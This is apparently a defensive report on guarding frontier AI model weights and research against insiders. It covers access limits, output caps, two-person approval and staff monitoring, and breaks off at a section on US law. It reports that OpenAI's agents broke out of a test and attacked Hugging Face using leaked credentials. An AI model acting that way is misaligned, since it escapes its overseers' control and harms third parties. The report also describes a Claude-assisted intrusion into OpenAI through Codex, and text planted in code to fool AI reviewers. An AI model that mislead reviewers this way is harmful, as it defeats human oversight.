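Employees' access should depend on their jobs. Just Security proposes only basic checks for most foreign employees, closer checks for those who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities, and the most rigorous review for the few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards. For the middle group, it would use a test from the military export rules that covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there.

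Screening staff for foreign ties is better than banning people by nationality because a person can pass the screening, but it falls more heavily on those with family abroad. An engineer who calls her parents in Shanghai every week, for example, has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. The company should therefore screen people of every nationality in the same role, including US citizens, and treat family contact as a reason to offer support rather than refuse access. Paid work for a foreign government agency, or a concealed business partner, is more serious. Government agencies may be able to help with the hardest checks, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 listed personnel vetting among the things they may offer willing AI companies. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that vets people for US security clearances, told C4ISRNET that automated tools are useful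 for finding patterns but that human analysts must judge context and intent. AI companies should do the same when they screen their own staff.

Limiting what one employee can do also protects that employee. If a researcher cannot copy a model's weights by herself, a foreign official has less to gain by threatening her family, and she can truthfully say that she cannot deliver what he wants.

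## Who can reach the weights and the research, and how can that access be narrowed?

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone there who could open the company's code could also read the technical details of many of its projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. They said OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository and kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, according to the November 2026 report, which NDTV carried.

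OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code, the critical details of its models or the weights. People familiar with its systems agree that the monorepo does not hold the weights but describe it as a large store of algorithmic secrets, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*. Outsiders cannot settle that disagreement, but both accounts suggest that OpenAI guarded its weights more closely than its research.

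In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which means every employee could have read the stolen details.

### What one stolen account could reach

In July 2026, three researchers from the security startup Hacktron tested what they could reach with a stolen OpenAI login. They started with the company's public discussion forum, which runs on software from an outside supplier, Discourse. Using Anthropic's Claude models, they exploited a flaw in how Discourse processed images and took control of the forum's server. There they found login tokens, the strings of characters that keep a user signed in, including some that belonged to OpenAI employees. Because of a separate mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system, the tokens also worked on ChatGPT.

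One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's private code on GitHub. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) recounts that the researchers used that account to submit a harmless proposed change to the monorepo less than 72 hours after finding the first flaw. They then stopped and reported what they had found. The employee only had to have logged in to the forum, and did not have to click on anything or make a mistake.

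Hacktron says it did not read OpenAI's source code, and OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of code changes and of information about private repositories. So nobody outside the company knows how much a real thief could have copied. The researchers thought the connected services could in theory also have included Slack and email. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem within about 14 hours of the report, partly by narrowing what a forum login could do.

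Independent researchers told The New York Times that they had found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that could have exposed the company's code. They said the company at first disregarded them, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI says it acted immediately on the flaws researchers reported.

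### Giving people only what they need

The principle of least privilege is that each person should have only the access their current task requires. Companies usually begin with role-based permissions, which grant access by job rather than by individual. For example, a payroll clerk can open salary records, and an engineer on the image team can open that team's code. RAND expects even an SL1 company to have a few such roles.

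Roles tend to be too broad, however. If "engineer" is one role and all the code is in one repository, every engineer can read everything. GitHub's permissions don't solve this, because they apply to a whole repository and cannot hide one folder from someone who can read the rest. As Plumb explains, GitHub can require a reviewer to approve changes to particular files, but that doesn't limit who can read them. OpenAI never accepted Hacktron's proposed change, but a thief who only wanted to read the code would not have needed OpenAI's approval. A company that wants to hide a training method from most of its engineers has to put the code for it in a separate repository.

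Just-in-time access is meant to stop people from keeping permissions they no longer need. A researcher might ask to open a restricted dataset for eight hours and give a reason. The system grants the request, records it and withdraws the access that evening. A thief who takes over the account the following week gets much less access, unless they also get approval for a new request. This control is weaker against a malicious employee with a genuine reason to ask, and it does almost nothing if the system approves every request automatically.

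The company also needs to control the devices its staff use. On a managed laptop, it can enforce encryption, block USB drives and erase the contents remotely if the laptop is lost. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban personal devices for AI research and restrict clipboard copying and screen capture. Clipboard controls might have hindered Linwei Ding, who pasted Google's documents into a notes app on his work laptop, but they cannot stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone.

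Device checks can also block stolen logins, since a token would fail on an unrecognized computer. They might not have stopped Hacktron, though, because the researchers reached GitHub through Codex. Codex runs on OpenAI's own service, so a check on the device connecting to GitHub could have missed them.

### Using a model without holding a copy

Few people need to copy a model's weights, so a developer can restrict access to weights far more tightly than access to code. At SL2, the developer's servers may still hold several copies, because researchers duplicate the weights for their own experiments. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a small number of central locations, and researchers cannot make more copies themselves.

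They then work with the model through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND describes three kinds:

- **Fixed functions.** The researcher sends text and receives text. Someone adjusting the model can also send it training signals, but nobody can open the file.
- **Any code, with limited output.** The researcher runs whatever program they like on a secure server, but only a trickle of data can come back out.
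- **An isolated room.** The researcher has full access on computers with no outside connection, and guards keep storage devices from entering or leaving.

The fixed functions need careful design, because a program could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling even a function that returns one weight at a time. The other two options exist because fixed functions are too limited for some research. Many popular tools for debugging models or studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, so adopting these interfaces would mean rebuilding them.

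Encryption normally protects a file in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an administrator of that computer could copy them from its memory. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the chip, which even the administrator cannot read. For this to work, the chip must generate the key itself, never release it, and run only approved code that outputs only the model's answers.

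RAND's experts overwhelmingly favored confidential computing as a next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production use on AI chips. The versions then available for those chips did not protect against physical attacks. Even with confidential computing, the company must trust whoever approves the code, because a malicious version could output the weights.

### Slowing the way out

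A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Copying it out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for an office connection. At 8 megabits per second, it takes about 11.6 days, which gives a security team time to notice.

A thief may not need the whole file. Models often work acceptably when compressed to half a byte per parameter. Many are also divided into specialized parts, so RAND warns that as little as a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. A quarter of the example model, compressed this way, is 125 gigabytes (GB).

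| Limit on outgoing data | Whole file (1 TB) | Compressed quarter (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 1.4 days |
| 50 GB a year (5 percent of the file, RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 GB a year (1 percent, RAND's example for SL3) | 100 years | 12.5 years |

RAND therefore advises setting the cap as if the model were at least ten times smaller than its file. The cap also has to cover everyone's combined output. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each have 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. A thief with one account would need 83 years to take the whole file, but a thief who controlled all 50 could take it in 20 months, and the compressed quarter in about ten weeks.

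RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about these caps. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. A strict cap is much more practical on a research server than on a popular service. A chatbot that produced a billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, at about four bytes each, would send out 4 GB daily and use up a 50 GB annual allowance in under two weeks. The company would also have to check that the outgoing data was ordinary text.

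Caps do very little to protect insights. Ten pages describing a training method take up about 30 kilobytes as plain text, so even the 10 GB annual limit, spread evenly over the year, would allow them to leave in about a minute and a half.

### What RAND recommends and what the companies say

The table combines the main access controls in RAND's two cumulative frameworks.

| Level | Weights | Research and code |
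|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access only for relevant groups, with a log | A few basic roles |
| 2 | Stored only on servers; physical security keys for sensitive access | Company-managed devices; sharing only with teams that need the information |
| 3 | A few central copies; copy-resistant interfaces; no permanent access | Just-in-time access to privileged accounts; formal compartments; no personal devices |
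| 4 | Physically separate servers; caps on all output, enforced by hardware; confidential computing | Encryption between compartments; systems running sensitive work kept off outside networks |
| 5 | A completely isolated network, or tamper-resistant devices that cannot output the weights | No one in more than one top compartment; work only at approved sites |

For SL3, RAND also suggests that up to 100 people could run their own code with limited output, 50 could use the isolated room and 20 could copy the weights. Some experts insisted that nobody could secure the weights unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others called such a reduction unnecessary or unrealistic. Better interfaces make it easier to reduce access, because researchers who can run experiments through them have less need for the weights file itself.

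AI companies describe their own controls mostly in general terms, and outsiders have verified little of what they say. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender’s Window* in 2026 that the company was investing in least privilege and network isolation, and using its own models to find accounts with too much access. He did not say how many people could reach the weights. OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work that August, and Brockman later said they had found and fixed "a number of serious issues". In November it announced another round of security work and more than quadrupled its rewards for reports of critical flaws, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (in Romanian).

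Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing data from the systems that hold its weights. Shortly beforehand, it had narrowed the security standard that those limits were meant to meet. The standard no longer required protection against insiders who could get access to systems that process the weights, though they are the people best placed to steal them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels aligned with RAND's for models with certain dangerous abilities, but that recommendation doesn't show who at Google has access to what.

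Employees' conversations can expose sensitive details about models even when the weights are protected. In late October 2026, the security startup Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed such details. According to NDTV, Anthropic said the data accessed included business contacts and basic account records.

### What compartments cost

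Caps cannot stop an insight from leaking, so a developer has to limit who learns it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that, starting at ISL3, the company list its compartments, give them codewords, name the people allowed into each and enforce those lists through its login system. At ISL4, encryption and the operating system would prevent even an administrator in one compartment from reading files in another.

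Compartmentalization can slow research because researchers often make progress by combining ideas. Suppose one team finds a cheaper way to train and another finds a better way to select data. If neither can see the other's results, they may never discover that the two methods work badly together, or both may waste weeks on an experiment that a third team has already tried. Los Alamos reorganized quickly in 1944 partly because its scientists knew about one another's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that the strictest rule, under which nobody works in two top compartments, particularly hampers AI research.

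RAND's experts disagree about how burdensome strict measures would be, and the disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has measured how much a given set of compartments would delay research. Commercial pressure pushes companies toward openness. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

A developer can reduce the drawbacks of restricting access by restricting only what would do serious damage if lost. A new training method that gives the company a year's lead might belong in a compartment of 20 people, while the code for the app's buttons can stay open to every engineer. The company should also review compartments regularly and open them once competitors have published the same idea. A few senior researchers could have access to several compartments to catch duplicated work, though this would make each of them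 a more valuable target.

### AI agents with staff access

Companies may have relied, without realizing it, on their codebases being hard to navigate, and AI agents weaken that protection. OpenAI's monorepo was so dense and complicated that a person with access might have struggled to find anything valuable in it. An agent can search it quickly and explain what it finds, so an employee with access to 100,000 files they would never have read can now ask which ones describe the company's best training methods.

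Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan used an internal AI tool at OpenAI in a similar way. Besides his alleged questions about meeting rooms, a court filing says he used it to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

The risk is greater if an agent searches with its own permissions rather than those of the person asking. If a company's assistant can read every project, an engineer with no access to a secret project could ask for a summary and receive one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly worried about leaks of this kind. Telling the assistant to keep secrets is a weak defense, since users may talk it into revealing them. The search system should check the user's permissions first and give the assistant only documents that the user could open. The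 company should also not train a widely used assistant on restricted research, because it cannot easily control which users can get that information from the model.

Agents also hold their own access, often for long periods. In December 2025 OpenAI said that more than 92 percent of its technical staff used Codex and that Codex reviewed every proposed code change inside the company. If each agent can open everything its user can, anyone who takes over the user's account also gains a fast and capable assistant. An agent can also misuse access when nobody has taken over the account. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, they used leaked login details as well as unknown software flaws.

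Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that companies should start with the credential an agent uses rather than the agent itself, and find out what that credential can read, what it can change and which other systems it can reach. He recommends giving each agent its own identity, with narrow permissions that expire quickly. If an engineer asks an agent to fix a bug in the billing code, the agent should be able to read and edit only the billing code, and only for that task, even though the engineer can open much more. The log should record both the agent and the person who gave the instruction.

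Short-lived permissions offer limited protection against a software agent, which can copy a lot of data before they expire. The access tokens that GitHub issues to connected apps expire after an hour, so a stolen token can't be used the next day. But a program copying 1 megabyte per second can take 3.6 GB in that hour, which is a large amount of code. Restricting what the agent can read therefore matters more than shortening its access.

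## When should an action need two people's approval?

Even when a company tightly limits access, a few people must still be able to copy a model's weights or change the code that trains it. Multi-party authorization blocks a sensitive action until at least two people approve it, so a malicious insider needs an accomplice, a careless colleague or a second account.

### From missile keys to access requests

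The US military applies a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two people present must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile control center, two officers must turn their launch switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another control center must normally send the same command before the missiles launch.

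The software version has five parts:

1. An employee asks to do something specific, such as copying one model to one new server, and gives a reason.
2. A second person who understands the request approves or refuses it.
3. The system checks that they are two different people, not one person with two accounts.
4. The permission expires after a short time, as with other just-in-time access.
5. A log that neither of them can edit records the request and the decision.

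Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) argued that every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models should use two-person approval, and that even small AI companies could manage it.

### Splitting a key

An administrator who controls an approval system's software may be able to skip the approval. Threshold cryptography makes that much harder by splitting the key that unlocks a file among *n* people, so that any *m* of them can use it together but a smaller group cannot. Thiergart and colleagues would accept either a split key or an approval system for operations on weights.

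The simplest method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is the height at which a secret line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives a different point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the key. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. A company can require three people by using a curve that takes three points to determine.

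When the holders combine their shares of the key, one computer briefly has the whole key. More advanced methods avoid this by having each holder's device do part of the unlocking with its own share, so nobody ever assembles the key.

With a three-of-five key, two corrupt holders cannot unlock the file, and the company can lose two shares and still open it. The spare shares would be valuable at SL5, where RAND allows no other way to recover a lost key.

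A split key doesn't guarantee that its holders know what they are approving. If three people unlock the weights for a program that secretly copies them, the split key has not prevented the theft. The company also has to control which programs can run.

### Refusing programs that nobody reviewed

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how the company enforces two-person approval on Borg, the system that runs its services across its data centers. An engineer other than the author has to approve most changes to the source code. A locked-down system then builds the program and issues a signed certificate recording which code went into it. When someone tries to start the program, Borg checks whether it meets the rules for that service. If it doesn't, Borg blocks it, even if the person is otherwise allowed to start programs there.

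Settings go through the same review, so an engineer can't make an approved program misbehave by changing an option. Changes to the rules also need review. At least once a day, the system checks that running programs still comply. In announcing its paper on the system, Google (2019) counted outsiders with stolen employee credentials as an insider risk. Neither they nor dishonest employees can run unreviewed code alone.

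The certificate shows where a program came from, but not whether the reviewer understood the code. Google also acknowledges that it often lacks the same review controls for outside developers' changes to the open-source software it uses.

Google found that human review before deployment does not suit the repeated small changes of developing machine-learning code, and it uses unspecified "alternative controls" instead. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues suggests a workable division in which unreviewed experiments would run in confined environments, while systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights would run only tested and signed code. Researchers could try ideas quickly but would need a review before a change reached the main training run.

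### Which actions should need a second person

Requiring two approvals is most worthwhile for actions that are rare and could do serious damage before anyone can reverse them. Five operations at an AI developer are strong candidates.

| Operation | What the second person should check | Additional safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | Why existing copies won't do, and where the new one will go | At SL3, several approvers, including a senior executive such as the security chief |
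| Changing a production system prompt | The exact wording, and who asked for it | No way to release an edit without review, as xAI said happened with Grok |
| Altering training code | The whole change, not just the author's description | Automated tests, and a record of which version each training run used |
| Switching off logging | What will go unrecorded, and for how long | A separate log that records the shutdown |
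| Granting administrator rights | Whether the person needs them, and when they expire | An approver from another team |

Creating administrators and switching off logging deserve the strictest treatment because they can defeat the other controls. Someone who can create an administrator without anyone else's approval may be able to create their own approver, and someone who can switch off logging can hide what they do next.

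RAND adds that nobody should be able to bypass the two approvals for sensitive code, whether through a "force submit" button or by editing the files directly. At SL5, it extends the rule to physical presence, so even authorized staff cannot work alone with the systems that hold the weights.

### What companies say they have done

In the most specific published account, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic says that an employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code.

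This covers less than the company called for in 2023, and in 2025 the company was still trying to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Still, two-party approval should make theft harder for insiders who can request access to the weights, the group that the company's security standard did not cover.

OpenAI said in 2024 that access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one person. Google's description of its system covers user data and other sensitive information but does not discuss model weights.

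Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted parts of the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out its safety plans, partly to avoid helping attackers. That is reasonable, but all full-time employees receive the complete version, so the redactions do not keep the information from insiders.

### The arithmetic of collusion

Suppose that 200 people can copy the weights and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that none is corrupt is 0.999^200, or 81.9 percent. The chance that exactly one is corrupt is 200 × 0.001 × 0.999^199, or 16.4 percent. That leaves a 1.7 percent chance of two or more.

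| People with access | Chance of at least one corrupt person | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

If one corrupt person can steal the weights, cutting access from 200 people to 20 reduces the risk of theft about ninefold. Keeping access at 200 but requiring two people's approval reduces it about tenfold. Doing both reduces it almost a thousandfold, so a company should not treat a second approval as a substitute for limiting access.

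The 0.1 percent figure is only an assumption. If the true figure were 1 percent, the chance of at least two corrupt people would be about 60 percent in the group of 200 and 1.7 percent in the group of 20. On the other hand, two corrupt people who don't know about each other have to find each other, and each risks exposure by approaching a colleague.

### When the two people are not independent

The calculation understates the risk if whatever corrupts one person also affects the other. An intelligence service that has recruited one employee and needs a second can ask the first which colleagues are unhappy or in debt. If a corrupt person in the group of 20 has a one-in-four chance of bringing in a colleague, the chance of a corrupt pair is about 0.5 percent, roughly 25 times the figure in the table.

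A manager may be able to get a harmful request approved by an honest subordinate. An engineer whose boss asks for a quick approval before a product launch may feel unable to refuse, or may assume that the boss has a good reason. The approver should therefore not report to the requester. The system should also choose the approver at random from a qualified group, because a requester who can choose will look for the person least likely to ask questions. The US government security guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on similarly advises organizations to consider rotating approvers to reduce collusion.

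Approving without reading is probably a more common problem than conspiracy. Suppose each corrupt person in the group of 200 makes one malicious request, and honest colleagues approve one in ten of these without noticing. The chance that at least one request succeeds is about 2 percent, slightly higher than the chance that the group contains two corrupt people. If colleagues approve half of the requests, the chance rises to almost 10 percent.

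An outsider can also take over two employees' accounts and approve their own request. The researchers who broke into OpenAI's forum found login tokens belonging to more than one employee. Requiring a touch of a physical security key for each approval helps, because a stolen token or password is then not enough. For SL4, RAND also proposes a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to weights take effect. Otherwise, an attacker with several employees' devices could propose and approve a change overnight, before anyone else saw it.

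### Delay, fatigue and emergencies

Approvals take time, and too many of them make people careless. If 100 researchers each make three requests a day and each request takes five minutes to check, the company needs 25 hours of reviewing every day. Approvers will start clicking "yes" without checking. In 2022 an attacker got into Uber's systems by sending a contractor repeated login requests until the contractor accepted one. The contractor was approving a login rather than a colleague's work, but a tired approver could make the same mistake.

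The best way to prevent careless approvals is to reduce the number of requests that need one. If researchers can run most experiments through an interface that never exposes the weights, only unusual requests need a second person. The security team can also send occasional fake requests that an attentive approver should reject. If approvers accept many of these, the second approval provides little protection.

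In an emergency, such as a service failing at night, no approver may be awake. Google lets a developer override its check in an emergency. The developer must give a reason, and the system keeps a copy of the code and alerts the central security team and the team responsible for the service. A developer could still misuse the override, but these safeguards make it difficult to do so secretly.

An override is reasonable for restoring a service but not for copying weights, since fixing an outage rarely requires copying them to a new location. Actions that reduce access should need only one person. Anyone on the security team should be able to suspend an account or cut a connection immediately, and an engineer on duty should be able to restore the last approved system prompt. Restoring that access can wait for a second person's approval.

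### When the requester is a senior executive

The nuclear two-person rule does not apply to the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Launch officers prevent each other from acting without orders, but it is not their job to judge the order. An AI company has the same gap if two engineers will approve whatever the chief executive wants.

According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive. This recommendation does not show that Anthropic or anyone else has such controls.

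The simplest control is to give executives no access to the weights, since running a company rarely requires copying them. If an executive makes a sensitive request or asks to change the approval rules, one approver should be an engineer who understands the request and another should be someone the executive cannot fire, such as a security officer who answers to the board. Staff also need a way to report suspicions that a leader is pressing colleagues to approve requests. At SL4, RAND recommends telling staff how to report suspected illegitimate access to someone outside the company, such as the FBI, when a senior official is involved.

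### Can an AI system be the second party?

AI reviewers could solve much of the fatigue problem. An AI system can check every line of a long change within minutes, at any hour. It also has no career that a manager could threaten and no relatives that a foreign government could detain. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially changes to less sensitive files.

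The argument against counting an AI's review as the second approval also rests on the need for independence. An insider can privately test a malicious change against a copy of the reviewing model until it passes, which is much harder to do with a human colleague. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may plant text in code to mislead AI reviewers. Some insiders could also alter the reviewer's instructions or training. A model reviewing code it wrote may miss its own mistakes. When an employee's AI agent approves that employee's request, only one person has made a decision.

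AI review is therefore better as an additional check than as a replacement for the second person. It can explain a change to the human approver, point out anything suspicious and hold the request until someone investigates. The AI's approval might be enough for minor changes that a company can easily reverse. The company should still require two people to approve copying weights, switching off logs or granting administrator rights, and neither person should be able to change the AI reviewer's instructions alone.

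## How are employees monitored, and what does the law allow?

Even with access limits and second approvals, employees can do most of their daily work without asking anyone. To find out whether someone is misusing that freedom, a company has to record what employees do and have somebody review the records.

### What a company records

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | Which account signed in, when, and from which device and network | Whether the account's owner was using it |
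| File access | Which documents and code an account opened or copied | Why the person needed them |
| Uploads | Where data went, how much, and sometimes what it contained | Photographs of a screen, or anything a person remembers |
| Messages | The text of work email and chat | Conversations on personal phones |
| Questions to internal AI tools | What someone was trying to find | Questions to outside chatbots |
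| Badge use | Which doors a card opened | Who was carrying the card |
| Cameras | Who entered a place | Rooms without a camera |

A central system usually collects these records and sorts them by person and time so that the company can spot contradictions. Google's alert, for example, flagged employees whose badge and login appeared in different places.

Data loss prevention (DLP) software checks each transfer against a list of rules. Some rules concern content, such as a "confidential" label, a project's codeword or a passage that matches a protected document. Others concern the destination, such as a USB drive or a personal cloud account. The software can record the transfer, warn the employee or block it. People can often get around content rules by encrypting a file or by changing its format, as prosecutors said Linwei Ding did by converting material to PDFs. These methods are less effective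 against destination rules, which don't depend on the file's contents or format.

Behavioral analytics software compares a person's activity with their usual level. Suppose a researcher opens an average of 40 internal documents a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of daily variation) of 15. A day with 130 documents is (130 − 40) / 15 = 6 standard deviations above average, and software set to alert at 3 would flag it. The software can also compare the researcher with colleagues in similar jobs. If the whole team opened far more documents than usual that day, the most likely explanation is a shared deadline.

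### From a log entry to a decision

Suppose an engineer uploads 38 files to a personal cloud account at 11:40 p.m. Monitoring software on the laptop logs the account, the device, the file names and the destination. The data loss prevention (DLP) software raises an alert because the destination is a personal account and 12 of the files are labeled confidential. Behavioral analytics also shows that the engineer has never used this cloud service from work before. The company can reasonably let the software block further uploads to that address immediately, since a block does little harm if the engineer is innocent.

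The next morning an analyst reviews the alert, ideally with a code in place of the engineer's name. The analyst checks whether the login came from the usual laptop and location, whether the files belong to the engineer's current project, and whether anyone approved the transfer. Many alerts should end here, for example because the files are slides that the company has already cleared for a conference. If the login looks suspicious, an outsider may have stolen the account, and the analyst should lock it and phone the engineer.

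If the analyst still can't explain the upload, they ask someone in the legal department to approve opening the files and revealing the engineer's name. The company preserves the records, searches further back and suspends the engineer's access to sensitive material. It does this before the interview, because a guilty person who knows about the investigation may start deleting or copying files. Ding kept his access for three weeks after Google first questioned him.

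Two people then interview the engineer, starting with an open question such as "Can you tell us about the files you moved on Tuesday?" This gives the engineer a chance to explain and doesn't reveal how much the company knows. In the United States, unionized employees can ask for a union representative if they reasonably believe the interview could lead to discipline.

Someone other than the analyst should make the decision. If the engineer had permission, the company restores access and closes the case. If the engineer ignored the rules to finish some work at home, a warning and a check that the copies are gone may be enough. Evidence of theft justifies dismissal and a call to the FBI. In every case, the company should record whether the alert was useful so that it knows which alert rules to change.

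### Why test scores overstate success

Companies rarely share their logs, so researchers mostly test insider-threat detectors on the CERT dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University created by simulating a company. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), one widely used version contains 32.8 million logged activities by 1,000 employees, including 7,316 abnormal ones that experts planted among the records of 70 employees.

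Some published scores on the CERT dataset are very high, but accuracy is a poor measure for data this imbalanced. Only about one activity in 4,500 is abnormal, so a program that labeled every activity normal would be 99.98 percent accurate. Seven percent of the simulated employees are malicious, probably a far higher share than at any real company.

CERT's simulated data is also crude. For *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), five experts rated the realism of log entries from 1 to 5. CERT averaged 1.78, partly because its emails are mostly meaningless strings of words, while data from a competition among real students averaged 4.25. The team then simulated its own companies, with AI agents as employees, and tested four detectors on CERT and on the new data. The detectors' F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct, were between 0.91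 and 0.96 out of 1 on CERT but between 0.69 and 0.82 on the new data.

The detectors did much worse when Yu and colleagues trained them on CERT and tested them on the new companies. Three of the four detectors labeled everything malicious. The new data are also synthetic, and their makers had an interest in showing that CERT was inadequate. But a detector that fails on a different simulation is unlikely to work in a real workplace.

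Beadles and Cain (2026) point out in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* that the creators of CERT, a synthetic dataset, warned against treating results on synthetic data as a guide to real use. But *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) describes CERT as real company data.

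That study does report the number of false alarms a day, which is more useful than accuracy. Requiring several kinds of evidence before an alert cut false alarms from about 80 a day to 6.3 in the 1,000-person company. At the same rate, a developer with 5,000 staff would have about 32 a day, or 16 hours of work if each took half an hour to review. Another setup produced only 0.42 false alarms a day but caught almost no insiders. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reporting false alarms at a realistic base rate, because innocent staff far outnumber guilty ones.

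### Can language models read the logs?

Language models can analyze emails, file names and login records together and explain why something looks suspicious. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) tested a system in which one model turns each group of ten logged events into 17 risk scores and a second model assesses the scores in sequence. On the CERT dataset, the best setup caught 94 percent of the malicious groups, and 49 percent of its alerts were correct.

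This result is less impressive than it sounds because malicious groups made up 46 percent of the test sample, so a program that flagged everything would have been correct 46 percent of the time. The published figures imply that the system wrongly flagged about 86 percent of the innocent groups. The sample also came entirely from the logs of malicious employees, and Alghamdi and colleagues expect more of the alerts to be false on realistic data. But they used fairly small models, so the result doesn't show how well a leading model would do.

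*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models on 51 days of records from a simulated company with three insider threats. Models with equally accurate final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how often they raised false alarms about normal activity. A buyer who compared only the verdicts would miss this difference, which the security team would quickly notice.

The malicious insider in Flynt's simulation copied files, compressed them and moved them to a cloud folder on different days, so a model that processed one day at a time could not detect the whole theft. In another simulated attack, a caller tricked an employee by phone and then logged in to that employee's account. The weaker models detected this attack but misidentified the victim as a culprit. A rule requiring two separate warning signs reduced noise but could not catch the careless insider, whose only mistake was leaving a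 password in code. A company therefore needs different alert rules for carelessness and theft.

Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. *RedChronos* (2025) describes a language-model system in use at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Its developers estimate from past logs that it can cut the number of log samples staff have to analyze by about 90 percent, but this estimate doesn't measure how many insiders the system would catch or miss.

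### The slow thief and the busy researcher

Ding uploaded 1,255 documents over about 250 working days, an average of five a day. He probably didn't spread them evenly, but another employee could. A researcher whose daily total typically varies by 15 documents could copy five extra without looking unusual. Someone who increases the amount gradually may also shift the monitoring software's baseline, so that it treats the theft as normal.

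Beadles and Cain tried to separate two signs of an attack in the CERT data, the presence of activity and the amount of it. They detected short attacks mainly because activity appeared where there was usually none. The amount of activity helped detect longer attacks, but became less reliable as they added more noise to the data. A research laboratory is full of such noise, because people work late before deadlines, read widely when they join a project, and move huge files between servers for ordinary experiments.

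A thief with authorized access can open the same files as an honest colleague, apparently for the same purpose. The thief's behavior differs when they move the files somewhere they shouldn't. A company is therefore more likely to catch someone who steals files gradually by monitoring every transfer out of its most sensitive storage than by scoring how unusual each person's daily activity is.

### What OpenAI says it does

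AI developers publish little about how they monitor staff. By March 2024 OpenAI was advertising for someone to lead its insider-risk work by combining data from several sources, overseeing data loss prevention, and investigating suspicious activity with the legal and human resources departments. Candidates had to know how to use behavioral analytics. The advertisement shows what OpenAI wanted to do, but not how well it does it. In July 2025 Ferra.ru's Russian-language article *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа* reported that the company also used fingerprint scans for some rooms and blocked internet connections by default.

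After the arrest of its engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI said it had used its own models to trace the origin of a hidden recorder and identify the employee who had planted it. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* quotes the statement, which gives no details of what the models did. OpenAI did not respond when the Los Angeles Times asked for more information.

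The criminal complaint relies on more ordinary evidence, such as the chatbot prompts that prosecutors attribute to Alfozan. The conference room had no camera when someone planted the recorder, but the complaint says other cameras showed him nearby. In Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, cybersecurity adviser Adam Pilton said a human probably did the main investigative work and suggested that OpenAI had a marketing reason to credit its models.

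A model could well have helped by examining the device's software or searching large logs. But this was an easier problem than finding an unknown insider, because security staff had already found the recorder and so knew which room and roughly which days to investigate. Even if the accusation is true, the case doesn't show that the same models could have identified Alfozan beforehand.

### What US law allows

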